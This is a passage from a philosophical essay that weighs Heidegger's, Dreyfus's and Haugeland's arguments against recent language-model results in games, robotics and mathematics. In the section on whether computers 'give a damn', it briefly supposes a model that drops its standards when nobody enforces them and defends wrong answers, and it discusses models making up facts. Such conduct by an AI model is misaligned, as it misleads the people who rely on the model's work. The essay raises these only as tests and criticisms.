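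A language model picks out what is relevant in a way Dreyfus would not have expected. In his example, a teacher opens the window without considering the chalk dust. The model computes a score even for the chalk dust, and softmax never reduces a weight to exactly zero. For a text of 1,000 words, each set of queries and keys requires about half a million scores. A program that applied rules to stored facts one at a time could not feasibly check everything, but multiplying short lists of numbers takes little compute. The model can also use a great deal of information that is not in the text, such as what horses are allergic to. This information is spread through the parameters, so there is no store of separate facts to search.

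Shakeri objects that the model "demands" relevance by means of dot products but does not care about it. Relevance here can mean relevance to a task or relevance to someone who has something at stake. A receipt is relevant to a tax return whether or not it matters to the accountant who finds it. Dreyfus's regress concerned relevance to a task, so a system that reliably finds the right receipts has solved the problem and not merely imitated a solution. Whether anything is relevant *to the model*, in the sense that the model has something at stake, is a separate question that attention does not address.

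We can fairly judge whether a language model understands a task as we judge an apprentice, by how it handles a case nobody has shown it. One may still suspect that the model is only imitating people, because its parameters reflect what human writers have treated as relevant, but an apprentice also learns from others what to look for.

### The 2025 frame-problem benchmark

In 2025, Oka tested 13 models on the frame problem by asking them to act as a guide for a visitor to a city. The prompt listed ten facts, including that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, that the trains were late and that mimosas were in flower. Each model had to identify which facts affected the route to the library. Oka then added that the path near the café had closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

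A second task addressed the symbol grounding problem of how symbols get their meaning if a system only relates them to other symbols. Oka described an unknown object, a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to invent a story about it, imagine its emotions and explain how its warmth is related to its absorption of light.

Each model tried each task five times, for up to 60 points. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 53.6 on the city and 56.6 on the kluben. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 41 and 47 on the city, and several small models scored close to zero.

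These scores are weak evidence. The only judge was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models being scored. It gave the ordinary and compressed versions of one small model 28 and 19 points for the city, although Oka describes their answers as identical on the surface. More important, the prompt listed the ten candidate facts, and sorting them into relevant and irrelevant ones is much easier than noticing, among everything one knows, that something nobody mentioned matters. The kluben task tests whether a model can write consistently about an imaginary thing, and a model could do that perfectly even if its words had no connection with anything outside language.

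Other work from the period was less encouraging. *ProRAC* (2025) sorted the mistakes that language models made when reasoning about the effects of actions. Some concerned what an action leaves unchanged, which is the narrow frame problem. Others concerned indirect effects, like the spoon that moves with the cup, or the conditions an action needs to succeed. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a "prediction frame problem", in which models remain limited by their training data and cannot learn as they go. Both papers discuss models that are now old, and researchers have since tested the second claim directly.

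### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small games that come with no instructions. At each move the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Players must work out which patches are objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a program needs with the number a typical person needs.

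When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified result was 7.78 per cent by July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 per cent in November. These results are from the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their earlier reasoning.

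This counts against the claim that models cannot learn as they go. The parameters stay fixed during a game, but the model works out the rules from what happens and keeps them in its notes or earlier reasoning. Memory makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. But this learning lasts only for a single game. Eating a carrot permanently changed how Freeman's rabbit responded to every smell, whereas the language model starts its next game with the same parameters.

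Dreyfus would not have predicted how the models succeed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic description. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records where the player is, that it carries nothing and which way it faces. When it could run code, Astra wrote separate programs to find a path through a maze, fight guards and predict patrols. Zeng and colleagues raised scores on the public games to about 99 per cent by making models work "like physicists", writing each game's mechanism as a program and testing it against what happened.

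Newell and Simon would call these notes symbols that designate objects, but no programmer supplied them. Before Astra could write down the player's position, it had to identify one patch of colour among thousands as the player, and it did this without a rule. So the games support Dreyfus's view that explicit rules depend on a prior ability to see what matters, but count against his view that a digital computer could not have this ability without a body like ours.

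ARC Prize itself points out that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. Their designers made sure that there was something to find, which ordinary work does not guarantee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model can fall short of that standard for many reasons, so the result does not show that relevance was the difficulty, but it does show that success in closed games does not automatically carry over to real work.

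### Robots

Robots now offer some evidence on Dreyfus's requirement of a body like ours. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a round knob and hanging up a shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, robots were soon folding laundry, though they don't need clothes themselves.

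These robots learned their movements, but language models that nobody built to control robots can now do so too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

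Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF had two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. The Chinese outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every system designed for robots, but adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

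These results refute a strong version of Dreyfus's requirement, since a machine can hang up or unfold shirts without hunger, pain or a childhood. They fit a weaker version of his view better. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Like Dreyfus's experts, such a controller has no explicit instructions for walking, only connections shaped by training. Explicit reasoning here relies on practical skill, as Heidegger would have expected, although the two belong to different programs. The autumn's models are considerably better than those Anthropic tested, so this arrangement may not last.

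### The challenge from mathematics

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that if a network stays in one piece whichever single line is removed, one can choose closed loops in it that together run along every line exactly twice. OpenAI gives this as an example of the old problems the model has solved. A later model scored 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

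This is the hardest case for Heidegger. He held that detached knowing is a founded mode of being-in-the-world, and few things seem more detached than a theorem about abstract networks. Yet a system that has never hammered a nail or wanted shelter has proved such a theorem. The problem is worse because this happened while GPT-5.6 Sol was still scoring 7.78 per cent on games that ordinary people can solve.

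Heidegger's text best supports reading "founded" as a claim about dependence, on which there can be no knowing without involvement. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be a counterexample. Theory also came before practical ability, which would look like a refutation if "founded" described the order of development, but Heidegger was not making a claim about which comes first in time.

Heidegger gives one reason to expect machines to do well at mathematics early. He thought mathematics was narrower than history because it rests on a smaller range of presuppositions. Someone can follow a proof about networks without understanding jealousy or rent. That would explain why AI managed mathematics before housework, but it does not remove the difficulty. Heidegger still held that mathematics, like all knowing, is founded on being-in-the-world, even if it draws on less of it.

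### A world inherited through text

One reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol is not without a world, because it learned from people who have one. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), otherwise severe critics of language models, say in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the models exploit "the sediment of human worldhood encoded in language". Barandiaran and Almendros similarly observe that ChatGPT can group words about mothers, mice or forests only through the traces that people left in texts. GPT-5.6 Sol got the concepts of a network and a proof from human mathematicians, who had bodies, colleagues and practical concerns.

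Some philosophers reject this. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports an argument by Pinell, who draws on Gadamer's view that language is how people engage with the world and hand down a tradition. Pinell concludes that language models have not acquired language, since they lack a world, genuine understanding, a community to talk with and a history. He is right that a model doesn't grow up among speakers. But Gadamer also thought that tradition reaches us largely through texts, and models are trained on enormous numbers of them. A follower of Gadamer could therefore use the same theory to argue that models stand within a tradition, though a strange one.

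We can test the inheritance reply by looking for systems that learned without human traces. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules and games against itself, without any record of how people play, and beat the strongest existing programs. But people chose the games and defined winning, so AlphaZero is a counterexample only within limits that people set. A system that chose its own problems and developed new mathematics using only a proof checker would be a much stronger counterexample.

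The reply also has a drawback. If the model's involvement is second-hand, then knowing requires only that somebody was involved, not that the knower is. Collins used the case of Madeleine to make a similar point about common sense. Heidegger described idle talk as second-hand too, and thought it loses its connection to the things it is about. But the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was new, so second-hand understanding can evidently lead to new results, at least in mathematics.

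### A claim about Dasein only

Another reply is that Heidegger was describing Dasein, and machines are not Dasein. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, compares a chatbot to "a paradoxical Dasein without any 'Da'", meaning it lacks the "there" of a world in which things make sense to it. Heidegger called stones worldless, and Shakeri extends the description to the machine.

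This is correct as an interpretation of *Being and Time*. In section 69, Heidegger asks how science is possible as something people do, and the fact that a machine has found a proof does not show that any person could do mathematics without familiarity with a world.

But this reply limits Heidegger's claim to Dasein, so anyone who gives it can no longer use the claim, as Dreyfus did, to predict what computers could not achieve. Being-in-the-world would then be a condition of the human way of reaching theorems, and there would be at least one other way. Heidegger's condition could still be part of a theory of human cognition, but not of a theory of cognition in general.

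### Do computers have to give a damn?

The remaining reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol produced a proof but does not know that the conjecture is true. The American philosopher John Haugeland, a student of Dreyfus, gave the best argument for this reply. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) he wrote that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

Haugeland argued that readers of "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet" know at once that "it" is the raincoat because they know what raincoats and bathtubs are for. Language models now handle such sentences, and Barandiaran and Almendros note that researchers consider the standard test of this ability obsolete. Haugeland's deeper argument was that only someone who cares who they are can understand what is at stake in stories about guilt, folly or self-respect. In later work he made a similar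 argument about science. He thought scientists must care about the outcome of their work, because they have to insist that their results fit their standards and be willing to give up a cherished theory when the results do not.

Thomson illustrates the point with a chair, which cannot care about you even if you care about it. He thinks generative AI has intelligence without a mind, and connects this with its tendency to make up facts instead of recognising that it does not know.

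Haugeland could reasonably say that the mathematicians are the ones who know in the case of the cycle double cover conjecture, because they care whether the proof is sound and have a standard for deciding it. On this view, the computer was their equipment, as a telescope is an astronomer's. Shakeri recommends treating AI this way, as something ready-to-hand that serves a person who has to live with the consequences. But the comparison with a telescope is imperfect, because a telescope supplies observations and leaves the reasoning to astronomers, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the proof.

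Part of the dispute is verbal, as it was with the chess program. Defining knowing so that it requires having something at stake doesn't help us predict which theorems a model will prove. Haugeland's view becomes substantive when it predicts behaviour that researchers can measure. A system that did not care about truth should drop its standards when nobody enforces them, defend a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and fail to notice when its whole approach has gone wrong. If a model kept to its standards across very different situations, including ones where giving them up would be rewarded, it would be hard to justify saying that it "doesn't give a damn". Persistent failures of these kinds, in models that are otherwise superb mathematicians, would be good evidence for Haugeland.

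### Does the lack of a world cause hallucination?

Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that language models "hallucinate", or produce fluent but false statements, because they lack a world. They compare attention to Heidegger's network of references, but call the model's network "flat" because its words refer only to other words. Aristotle, Galileo and astronomy often occur together in texts, so a model might describe what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who was born nearly two thousand years after him. People rule this out because they understand themselves and others as living in time.

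Unlike most Heideggerian critics, they turn this into predictions. Errors should cluster where understanding depends on a structure Heidegger described, such as time, mood, the use of objects or the historical situation one is born into. They illustrate these predictions with continuations from GPT-4, a 2023 model. In one, a man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain. In another, a boy in East Berlin learns early that capitalism is the best path.

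One striking error in each category does not show that errors cluster. To show that, researchers would have to find that models make fewer mistakes on equally difficult questions that do not depend on time, mood or use. Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that newer models are less likely to make the mistake about Aristotle. They attribute the improvement to "scaffolding", such as further training and access to search, which they say hides the defect without curing it. If every success is credited to scaffolding and every failure to the architecture, no result could count against their view. They do suggest a fair test, which is to examine models without these additions.

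Their explanation of why models can't hold back is also doubtful. They say that the architecture has to continue the text and so can't decline, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. They mention that training has tended to reward complete answers and penalise refusals, which would explain much of the problem without reference to worldhood. Having a world doesn't prevent the problem either, since the people in the choice-blindness experiments had one and still fluently explained choices they had never made.

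### Optimisation as a view of the world

Shakeri's criticism does not depend on models making errors. Heidegger thought that physics began with a decision about what nature consists of, and Shakeri argues that training a network involves a similar decision that nobody states or debates. He calls this "optimization as ontology". Suppose half the commuters in a town leave home at seven and half at nine. A program that minimises the average squared error will predict eight, when nobody leaves, because that prediction is always wrong by one hour, for an average squared error of 1. Predicting seven is wrong by two hours half the time, for an average squared error of 2. Shakeri compares this to the way that, for Heidegger, public opinion levels everyone down to the average.

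Shakeri acknowledges that better methods can predict both groups. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so they do not average in this way. His main point is that all such methods calculate, and a system that calculates cannot ask whether it should. A program that assigns medical care to cut costs may do so by refusing expensive patients. A manager who uses it may feel that something is badly wrong, but Shakeri thinks the program never could, because it has no death to face and so nothing to care about. He concludes that people pursuing artificial general intelligence confuse calculation with care.

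Shakeri's argument moves too quickly from how a system came about to what it can do. An optimisation process can produce something that does not pursue what the process optimised. Evolution favoured whatever led people to have descendants, yet people use contraception and write poetry. Shakeri also says that attention treats words only as present-at-hand objects with measurable properties. One could also describe the signals between a carpenter's neurons purely as measurable quantities of chemicals and voltage, yet the carpenter still uses the hammer as a hammer. His examples of programs that could not question their goals are narrow systems for triage, policing and recommending content. A language model can at least write a good objection to the triage program. Shakeri would call that idle talk, and he says that no better algorithm could close the gap, so it is hard to see what would change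 his mind. His advice to leave irreversible decisions to a person who will bear the consequences is sensible even without this argument.

### Agents of a limited kind

Others place language models somewhere between a tool and a Dasein. Barandiaran and Almendros belong to a tradition, close to Merleau-Ponty's, that explains minds by the activity of living bodies. They set three conditions for an autonomous agent. It must produce itself through its own activity, as an organism does by feeding and repairing itself. It must also generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. Language models fail the first two conditions and meet the third only in part, since a person usually starts the exchange.

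Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless reject the view that the models are mere statistics. They call them "interlocutor automata", a kind of library that talks. Such an automaton has no purposes, but it can take part in activities that people's purposes have shaped, and people can have real conversations with it. They compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs. The standard setup of the ARC-AGI-3 games works in almost the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with notes alone and 99.9 per cent when its reasoning was preserved, which suggests that much of its difficulty was due to forgetting.

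The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines agency more broadly. He speaks of "agency without intelligence", and counts anything that can act on its surroundings without outside control as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros think this is too broad, and it does seem to include thermostats. But their own first condition may be too strict. A person who depended entirely on machines and other people's care to stay alive would not be maintaining themselves, but would still have goals.

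Evidence could count against either position. If models given memory and a long-running task kept abandoning the task or drifting from it whenever people stopped correcting them, Floridi's word "agency" would look premature. If a robot had to obtain its own power and spare parts, and its goals changed with how well it managed, it would come close to meeting Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions without being alive. It would also bear on Heidegger's definition of Dasein, because its continued existence would depend on what it did. But its success in finding electricity would not settle whether its existence was an *issue* for it, as Heidegger's definition requires.
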